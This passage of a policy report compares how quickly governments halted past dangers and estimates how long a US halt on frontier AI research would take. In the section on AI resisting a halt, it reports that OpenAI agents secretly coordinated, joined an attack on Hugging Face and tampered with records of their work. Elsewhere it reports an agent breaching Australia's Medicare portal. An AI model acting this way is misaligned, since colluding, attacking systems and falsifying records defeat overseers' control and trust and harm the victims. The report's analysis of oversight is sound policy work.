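The committee's staff call this gambling with the public's safety and say the forecast meant a crash every two years. But only a few hundred of the aircraft were flying at the time. If the risk was proportional to the number of aircraft, the forecast implied about a 2% chance of a crash before July. The bigger problem was that the forecast assumed 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly, although a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, long enough to lose the aircraft. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

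The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that the FAA also did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of the MCAS software until after the first crash. According to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, FAA staff began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS in January 2019, more than two months after the crash.

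A second Boeing 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed on the morning of 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. At 9:50 a.m. Beijing time the next day, about 20 hours after the crash, China's regulator told airlines to stop flying the model (Gandolfo, 2019, *China to Suspend All Boeing 737 Max 8 Flights After Fatal Crashes*). The airlines had until 6 p.m. to comply, so the grounding took effect about 28 hours after the crash (Reuters, 2019, *China suspends commercial operations of Boeing 737-8 planes*).

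China grounded its Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes before it knew what had caused two of the aircraft to crash. Its regulator explained that both planes were new and had crashed during take-off, which gave the accidents "some degree of similarity" (DW, *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes*, 2019). Singapore's regulator, CAAS (2019), suspended MAX flights about two days after the second crash and planned to gather more information during the suspension.

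The FAA waited for evidence before grounding the Boeing 737 MAX. On 11 March it told other regulators that it had no data to justify any action. Its acting administrator repeated this on the evening of 12 March, by which time China, Australia, Britain, France and Germany had grounded the aircraft. The next morning, Boeing showed FAA officials that the two flights that crashed had followed similar paths and that a part from the wreckage was in a position that allowed MCAS to activate. The FAA's head of safety immediately told the acting administrator to ground the fleet. The order came at 3 p.m., about 85 hours after the second crash. In a message to foreign regulators a week later, the FAA (2019) gave the new evidence of similarities between the flights as its reason.

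Some FAA engineers had wanted to act sooner. One produced a preliminary estimate that, according to an FAA official, suggested a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. NBC San Diego reports that senior officials overruled the engineers, while AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that the same inspector general's review found officials were waiting for better data. On either account, officials had a warning but considered it insufficient. If the risk was constant, 25% over 60 days is about 0.5% a day, so waiting until 13 March carried a nearly 2% risk of another accident.

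### The US bank rescue of 2008

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Three days later, the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, told congressional leaders that they needed a new law to rescue the financial system. The House of Representatives rejected a rescue bill on 29 September. Davis Polk's *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008), a law firm's briefing, recounts that the Dow Jones share index then fell by more points than on any previous day. Congress passed a revised bill, which became law on 3 October and set up a $700 billion programme, according to the chronology in PLI's *Financial Services Regulation Deskbook*.

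Blank Rome's *Summary and Analysis of the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008) quotes the law's purpose, which was to "immediately provide authority" to the Treasury. The Treasury was not ready to use that authority at once. The law was mainly meant to let the government buy troubled assets, but the Treasury decided to buy shares in banks instead. The first money reached the banks on 28 October, 25 days after the law passed and 43 days after Lehman failed.

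Lehman's failure was also a late signal. The New York Fed's *Financial Turmoil Timeline* shows the Federal Reserve had set up a new lending facility for banks nine months earlier, in December 2007. Officials knew the financial system was in trouble well before they asked Congress for the money and powers to rescue it. The rescue shows how long an urgent law can take, although it was not a halt.

### Restrictions at the start of COVID-19

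Health authorities in Wuhan publicly reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people. At about 2 a.m. on 23 January they announced that they would close Wuhan's transport links, and the closure began at 10 a.m.

Other governments had the same early reports and the example of Wuhan. On 31 January the United States declared a public health emergency and announced that it would bar most foreign nationals who had recently been in China, starting on 2 February. Italy declared a state of emergency the same day, but did not order a national lockdown until 9 March. The US government issued national guidance on 16 March but never ordered a national lockdown. On 19 March, California became the first state to order its residents to stay at home.

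Britain announced its lockdown on 23 March 2020, and the regulations took legal force three days later. In its November 2025 report on these decisions, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry called February 2020 a lost month. According to modelling it cited, a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. Infections had been growing exponentially, so each week of delay did more harm than the one before.

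### The pause on virus research in 2014

A government stopped research in only one of the five cases, that of "gain-of-function" experiments, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. In September 2011 a Dutch scientist announced that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a US government advisory board recommended that journals withhold details of this work and a similar American study. In January 2012, flu researchers began a voluntary moratorium that lasted a year.

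The government did not order a pause until 17 October 2014, after several accidents at its own laboratories. In June, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) discovered that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to anthrax. It then learned that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and on 11 July it closed two laboratories and stopped shipments from its high-security ones. None of these accidents came from a gain-of-function experiment, but they made it harder to argue that accidents didn't happen at the most secure laboratories.

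The pause stopped new federal funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The government only asked researchers to suspend work already under way, including privately funded work. It also had to decide which projects the rules covered. Officials later allowed 10 of the 21 projects initially affected to continue. They lifted the pause in December 2017.

### How long each stage took

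The table orders the cases by total time. Figures in brackets show the time since the previous moment. The MAX and the virus pause appear more than once because their times depend on which event counts as the first signal.

| Case | First signal | Official recognition | Binding order | In effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airspace | 8:14 a.m. | 9:05 a.m. (51 minutes) | 9:42 a.m. (37 minutes) | 12:16 p.m. (2.6 hours) | 4 hours |
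| MAX in China, from second crash | 10 March 2019 | No separate date | 11 March (20 hours) | 11 March (8 hours) | 28 hours |
| MAX in US, from second crash | 10 March 2019 | 13 March (3 days) | 13 March (hours) | At once | 3.5 days |
| Closure of Wuhan | 31 December 2019 | 20 January (20 days) | 23 January (3 days) | 23 January (8 hours) | 3 weeks |
| US entry ban | 31 December 2019 | 31 January (31 days) | 31 January (same day) | 2 February (2 days) | 5 weeks |
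| US bank rescue | 15 September 2008 | 18 September (3 days) | 3 October (15 days) | 28 October (25 days) | 6 weeks |
| Italy's lockdown | 31 December 2019 | 31 January (31 days) | 9 March (38 days) | 10 March (1 day) | 10 weeks |
| Virus research, from 2014 accidents | 13 June 2014 | 11 July (4 weeks) | 17 October (14 weeks) | At once, for new funding | 4 months |
| MAX in China, from first crash | 29 October 2018 | No separate date | 11 March (19 weeks) | 11 March (8 hours) | 4.5 months |
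| MAX in US, from first crash | 29 October 2018 | 3 December (5 weeks) | 13 March (14 weeks) | At once | 4.5 months |
| Virus research, from 2011 experiments | September 2011 | December 2011 (3 months) | October 2014 (34 months) | At once, for new funding | 3 years |

In four of the nine rows that date recognition and the order separately, officials took longer to recognize the danger than to order a stop once they had recognized it. These four were the fastest of the nine. In the other five, officials knew about the danger fairly early and then went weeks or years without ordering a stop.

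The expectation is more accurate if recognition means accepting that a stop is necessary. The FAA took 135 days after the first crash to accept this, then grounded the aircraft within hours. Defined this way, the expectation is partly true by definition, because someone who can stop a danger and believes it must be stopped will usually stop it. The bank rescue is the exception, because officials decided within three days of Lehman's failure that they had to act but could not do so until Congress passed a law.

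Better monitoring would therefore shorten only part of the delay. The FAA had a written forecast of further crashes 100 days before it grounded the 737 MAX, and an earlier forecast would have made little difference if officials still considered the risk acceptable.

### What made some responses faster

Governments differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the causes of a fast response by comparing them. Comparing decisions within a single emergency is more informative.

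The MAX shows how much an unmistakable event can matter. The FAA had the same legal power and much the same evidence that MCAS was dangerous in December 2018 as in March 2019, and the main difference was a second crash. China's regulator had also let the aircraft fly for 133 days after the first crash, despite its stated policy of zero tolerance for safety hazards. On 11 September, the second impact had a similar effect because it ruled out an isolated hijacking. The virus experiments never caused a known outbreak, which may be why three years passed before the government acted.

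In the 2008 financial crisis, the US government acted faster where it already had the legal power. On 16 September, the day after Lehman failed, the Federal Reserve used its emergency lending powers to rescue the insurer AIG with $85 billion, according to Fox Business' *Financial Crisis Timeline*. The wider rescue needed a new law, which took until 3 October. Earlier that year, Congress had taken a similar time, 16 days, to turn a proposed economic stimulus into law. Two or three weeks is therefore a reasonable estimate for an urgent law that the president and the leaders of both parties support, though it rests on only two examples.

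No such delay affected the grounding of the MAX. The FAA's *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020) explains that the agency's head can issue immediately effective orders after determining that an air safety emergency requires them. The FAA used that power in its *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019). But it had the power throughout the previous 135 days, so having a legal power does not ensure that anyone will use it.

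Governments also act faster when one official can make the decision alone. Sliney could order aircraft to land without asking anyone, but a request for fighter jets had to go from FAA headquarters to the Pentagon's command centre and then to the office of the defence secretary. At 9:36 a.m., controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters to intercept United Airlines Flight 93. The FAA's Command Center replied that people well above them had to decide. Thirteen minutes later it raised the question with headquarters, where an official replied that "everybody just left the room". When the aircraft crashed at 10:03, headquarters had still not asked for help. The Boston centre had been much faster with Flight 11 because it ignored the official procedure and called the military directly.

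Having few people to command mainly shortens the last stage, carrying out the order. The FAA could reach thousands of pilots through 22 regional control centres, whose instructions the pilots were used to following. China's regulator had to instruct only the airlines, which together operated nearly 100 of the aircraft. Italy had to change the behaviour of about 60 million people. But the virus pause affected only 21 projects and was still among the slowest responses, because most of the delay came before the order.

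Officials also act sooner when a mistaken stop would cost little. In January 2020, closing the border to travellers from China was far cheaper for the United States than closing its own schools and businesses would have been. But cost doesn't fully explain the differences over the MAX. US airlines had 74 of the aircraft, fewer than Chinese airlines, yet the FAA waited more than two days longer than China to ground them. China and Singapore were willing to ground the aircraft before investigating, while the FAA wanted evidence that the crashes were connected. The House committee's staff also blame the FAA's closeness to Boeing, an American company. That closeness could have made officials more reluctant to act on weak evidence, but its effect is hard to separate from the agency's general habit of waiting for data.

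### How far the cases can be trusted

These few cases are well known because they were dramatic, and in all of them the government eventually acted. A fairer sample would include warnings that governments ignored altogether, which would make the typical delay longer. It would also include dangers that regulators dealt with so quickly that few people remember them, which would make it shorter.

The dates of recognition are partly matters of judgement. If the danger on 11 September was recognised when the controller first heard the hijacker, rather than after the second impact, recognition took about 11 minutes instead of 51, and the order took another 77 minutes instead of 37. The total is the same either way, so it is more reliable than the length of each stage. Hindsight also makes the first signal look clearer than it was. Wuhan's pneumonia cases could be identified as the start of a pandemic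 only in retrospect, because officials receive many similar reports that come to nothing.

None of these governments faced a threat that grew more capable from month to month. The hijackers exploited weaknesses in the FAA's procedures, for example by turning off the signals that identified three of the aircraft, but their attack was over in a morning. The MAX's software was no more capable in March than in October. COVID-19 comes closest, because infections grew quickly while governments deliberated, but the virus changed little in those months. Officials got better evidence as they waited, and the measures that could slow the virus in January could still slow it in March.

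## What a government halt on AI research would involve today

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic switch off its two newest AI models in less than two days. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials that Amazon researchers had obtained restricted information about cyberattacks from Anthropic's new model (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Citing a source at Anthropic, Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials phoned the company at 1 p.m. the next day to demand that it take the models down within 90 minutes. A letter imposing export controls followed at about 5:30 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

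Halting AI research would be harder than restricting access to finished models. The order covered access to two models at one company and, as Anthropic described it, did not require anyone to stop training new ones. Fable 5 was also a public product, so another company could test it and report a problem. A halt on research would have to cover several companies and work that outsiders can't see.

### What companies have to report

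California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (text of the law from Counsel Stack). New York's RAISE Act has a 72-hour deadline instead of 15 days, but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In the EU, a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act has deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

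Faster research alone would not trigger any of these deadlines. New York's definition of an incident, for example, covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. A company would not have to report a tenfold increase in its research speed as an incident unless one of these also occurred.

Both state laws also require large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are more likely to mention an acceleration, but they are due only every three months. In California, a company can set a different reasonable schedule, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The summaries go to state agencies, which may pass them to other authorities but don't have to. The federal government, which would probably have to be the one to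 order a halt, might therefore not see them.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, also found that neither state requires companies to hand over the test results behind their summaries or has an independent way to check them. They found that the laws don't specify which changes to an internal system require a new report before the next quarterly one, even though companies can keep modifying these systems without ever releasing a new version.

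Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers companies' internal use of their AI systems, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question. Kwon and Casper think the wording suggests it does, with an exception for systems that companies develop and use solely for scientific research. A company could try to use that exception for a system that only does AI research, the kind that matters most in an intelligence explosion.

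| Rules | In force | Deadline for incidents | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Summary every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Summary every 3 months |
| EU code of practice | August 2025 | 2 to 15 days | Disputed |

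### How long Australia waited to hear of a breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September, two to four months later, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

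Some of that time may have passed before OpenAI understood what its agent had done, as happened with July's attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed that intrusion, but an acceleration inside an AI company has no outside victim to notice and report it.

Stricter reporting deadlines might not have helped with the Medicare breach. Under New York's definition, a breach with minor effects would probably not count as a critical safety incident unless it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A delay of two to four months is similar to the 113 days it took for METR's judgement of Anthropic's progress to become public.

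### Who could order a stop

Congress has not given any agency a general power to halt AI systems. Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed a week before the June directive, did not create one either. Perez notes that the order names no one who may halt a model's release and expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. He surveyed forty sets of AI rules from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when work may resume.

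Officials would therefore have to rely on laws written for other purposes. The June directive used national-security export controls (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). US export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the country. A similar order could disrupt a company's research by stopping its foreign staff from using an unreleased model. But American staff could continue, so export controls are poorly suited to halting research.

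The government might also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the government could use the act to take control of so much computing power that private companies could no longer train leading models. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) counters that the act exists to secure supplies, and that no federal agency can restrict the development of frontier AI. The objection is strong if the government only wants data centres to do less. The first paper's argument assumes that the government wants the computing power for its own project, which is different from a halt.

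The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* claims that the government could already make US companies slow down "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time", but concedes that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress. A commenter on the project's post argues that all of them would, noting that the Supreme Court refused to let the president use another emergency economic law to impose tariffs. The commenter estimates that a new law and the detailed rules under it would take four to six years. Another reader replies that Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

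Ordinary regulation takes years, but the 2008 bank rescue became law 15 days after officials asked Congress for it. In June the executive branch acted without waiting for Congress or holding a public consultation. The 15-day figure is a better guide for an emergency in which the president and congressional leaders agree, but a disputed law might never pass.

A company could also ask a court to block the order. Under federal court rules, a judge can usually freeze an order for up to 14 days before hearing from the government, and can extend the freeze for another 14. After a hearing, a judge can block the order for as long as the case lasts. So a halt with a weak legal basis might begin within hours and then be suspended for months.

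Companies might also obey a halt even if they objected to it. Anthropic objected to the June directive but obeyed it. OpenAI protested but delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, even though its agreements with the government were voluntary. But delaying a product by a few weeks harms a company much less than stopping its research while competitors abroad continue.

The European Commission's legal powers are clearer. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it may ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce such requests with fines of up to 3% of the company's worldwide turnover, though it says it will normally try talks first. These powers cover models on the EU market, so they might keep a dangerous model away from European customers without stopping research in California.

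Finding a legal basis would probably cause less delay in China, judging by how quickly the authorities closed Wuhan and grounded the 737 MAX. But in both cases they knew where the danger was. Before ordering an AI company to stop, they would also have to find out what was happening inside it.

### Carrying out the order

A US order would have to reach only a few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier AI developers at roughly five, so officials could contact all of them in an afternoon.

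Finding the data centres would take longer. Companies spread their work across their own sites and rented ones, and the new state laws won't give investigators a list of them. New York will require large developers to disclose their offices and main owners, but not where they train or run their models. Investigators would have to ask the companies and their cloud providers where the research was running.

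Under the AI Futures Project's simplest proposal, companies could use their chips during a pause only to serve outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle. They would keep earning money from existing models but couldn't train new ones, and no one would have to decide which computing work counts as research. The plan wouldn't stop a company from stockpiling training data beforehand, or its staff from finding ways to run models more cheaply. A company could also ask a customer to generate data and send it back, so the project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

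The project suggests checking compliance by interviewing staff, protecting whistleblowers and threatening harsh penalties, and preferably also by adding auditors with about as much access as employees. METR had this kind of access at Anthropic, but Anthropic had agreed to it and could have ended it. A reader of the proposal objects that a company might withdraw access just when an audit was about to restrict its training. Auditors would therefore need a legal right to stay during a halt.

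AI systems might also resist a halt. In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues report that the agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own work. If automated researchers tampered with records during a halt, auditors who relied on a company's logs could miss research that was still running. Turning off the chips would be more reliable, but it would cut off the company's customers.

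Perez's evidence suggests that people often lack the technical means to stop an AI system. He had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI, and nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly technical ability for AI agents, and mostly legal or institutional for economic, social and information-related harms. These incidents were much smaller than an intelligence explosion, but they suggest that giving officials the power to order a stop isn't enough.

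### What would happen in other countries

A US halt would not bind Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and research. A domestic halt might therefore give governments about a year of extra time, or more if China stopped too.

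In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, September 2026). The channel could help one government tell the other about an incident quickly, but it doesn't commit either to stopping anything. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

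Checking compliance would be harder between rivals. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank Chatham House, argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models and training methods. If the United States and China had prepared nothing in advance, the AI Futures Project thinks each might temporarily have to shut down most of its AI chips. A shutdown would be easier to verify than a ban on research alone, but governments would be more reluctant to agree to it because it would interrupt many ordinary uses of AI.

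### From the employee letter to December

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. According to Perez, 1,293 people had signed by mid-September. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside companies and coordinating checks on what new models can do. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day.

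Governments moved more slowly. Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, November 2026). On 4 October, Trump set up a task force led by the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

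By 5 December, 130 days after the letter, Congress had not created a power to halt AI research. It was considering stricter controls on chip exports as part of its annual defence bill (The Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, December 2026). Those controls might slow foreign competitors but wouldn't stop research in the United States.

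These months show how slowly the government prepares, and the less it prepares, the more officials would have to improvise. The months are not a fair test of how quickly the government would act in an emergency, because most officials didn't think they were in one. The June directive is better evidence of that speed.

### Proposals to shorten the delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. Evaluators who saw internal data every day could notice an acceleration much sooner, but they would need someone in government who could understand their findings. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials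 directly.

Testing alone wouldn't be enough to halt AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed federal framework under which CAISI would evaluate new models but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, for example because it was short-staffed, the company could release the model anyway.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance which conditions would trigger emergency measures, so that they spend less time judging the evidence. The Institute for Progress proposes thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety work or to serving customers. A threshold helps only if people can measure whether a company has crossed it. Anthropic and METR had trouble doing that in 2026, even with a threshold as simple as a doubled pace.

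Amodei's outline would let the government block risky training, so officials would spend less time looking for legal authority. Perez proposes an emergency power to interrupt AI through infrastructure such as data centres, so that officials don't have to rely on the developer alone. He would also require companies to maintain a working way to stop their systems at every point where that is possible.

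The AI Futures Project suggests practising how to carry out and check a halt in advance. Companies could start by reserving 5–20% of their computing power for safety research and publishing the results, while auditors learned to check how the companies used their chips. The Institute for Progress wants the government and industry to build a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls the technical, legal and institutional tools for a halt an "off switch". Its research agenda lists open problems, including which chips governments would need to monitor after a halt and what an emergency plan should contain. The agenda would shorten the delay only once somebody had solved these problems.

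An international halt would take less time to negotiate if governments already had a text. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting "off-the-shelf" treaties that governments could sign in a crisis. They also recommend private channels between governments and between experts. They argue that rapid agreement may become possible only after a crisis has made inaction too damaging. Relying on such a crisis would be dangerous in an intelligence explosion, because AI systems might already be hard to stop when the first obvious one comes.

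Two other proposals would slow the research rather than speed up the government. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. If dangerous abilities were three such models away, the waits would add six to nine months in total. The AI Futures Project's proposal would bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. Both rules would have to be in place before an intelligence explosion began.

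Officials could use war games to find where their plans would fail. Chan and colleagues recommend simulating an intelligence explosion and cite exercises by the AI Futures Project and RAND, a research organisation. They also want governments to maintain emergency plans for several scenarios involving rapid AI progress, including a loss of control. They give no figures for how quickly players reached decisions, so past emergencies and the June directive remain better evidence of how fast governments decide.

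### The danger of abuse

A government with the power to stop AI research quickly could also use that power to punish a company. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow research everywhere except at a company it favours. The government could also use an emergency as an excuse to take control of the technology. The Institute for Progress makes resistance to misuse one of its tests for any new policy.

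The June directive shows why people worry, because the government pointed to a way around the model's safeguards but never disclosed a specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Because the directive remains unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether the government overreacted.

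The design of a halt affects how easily officials could abuse it. The AI Futures Project notes that a limit on computing power can apply equally to every leading company, while a limit based on estimated risk depends on the assessors' judgement and would be easier to turn against one company. The computing limit is also simpler and quicker to enforce, but it would stop careful companies as well as careless ones.

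Requiring a court to approve every halt in advance would reduce abuse but delay each halt by days or weeks. A better compromise might be a law that lets the order take effect at once, then requires published reasons, a prompt hearing and automatic expiry. Even a short halt could still badly damage a company. But without such a law, an emergency halt would probably rely on improvised powers with fewer safeguards.

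### How long it would take

The estimate below covers the halt latency for the leading US companies, which is the time from the first sign in a company's data until inspectors confirm that the research has stopped. Some figures come from measured delays in similar situations, and the rest are assumptions.

Without preparation, officials take 30 days to notice if the company reports as quickly as Anthropic did in August, or 113 days if they have to wait for an independent judgement like METR's. A tip could alert them sooner, as Amazon's did, but Amazon was testing a released model. Judging the evidence takes three days in the low case, as it did after the second 737 MAX crash, and 100 days in the high case, which is how long passed between the FAA's forecast of further crashes and its order to ground the aircraft.

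In the low case, officials order the halt under an existing power within a day, and companies comply within another day. In the high case, Congress takes 15 days to pass a law, as it did for the 2008 bank rescue, and a court then freezes the order for 28 days, for a total of 43 days. Carrying out the order takes another 25 days, as long as the Treasury needed to start using the bank rescue law. Checking compliance takes an assumed week in the low case and 78 days in the high case, the length of METR's visit to Anthropic.

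In the prepared scenario, evaluators already work inside the companies, a law already authorises a halt, and officials and companies have practised one. The figures for this scenario are assumptions, except for the 28 days that a court might still take. The high case allows a month for noticing and another for arguing about whether a company has crossed the threshold.

| Step | Unprepared, low | Unprepared, high | Prepared, low | Prepared, high |
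|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 30 days | 113 days | 1 day | 30 days |
| Judging | 3 days | 100 days | 1 day | 30 days |
| Finding legal authority | 1 day | 43 days | 0 days | 28 days |
| Carrying out the order | 1 day | 25 days | 1 day | 7 days |
| Checking compliance | 7 days | 78 days | 2 days | 14 days |
| **Total** | **42 days** | **359 days** | **5 days** | **109 days** |

An unprepared halt would therefore take between six weeks and a year, and a prepared one between five days and three and a half months. The steps could overlap, which would shorten the high totals. But a halt could also exceed those totals, because Congress might refuse to act or a court might block the order for longer. In the high case, preparation saves 250 days, 153 of them from noticing and judging the danger sooner.
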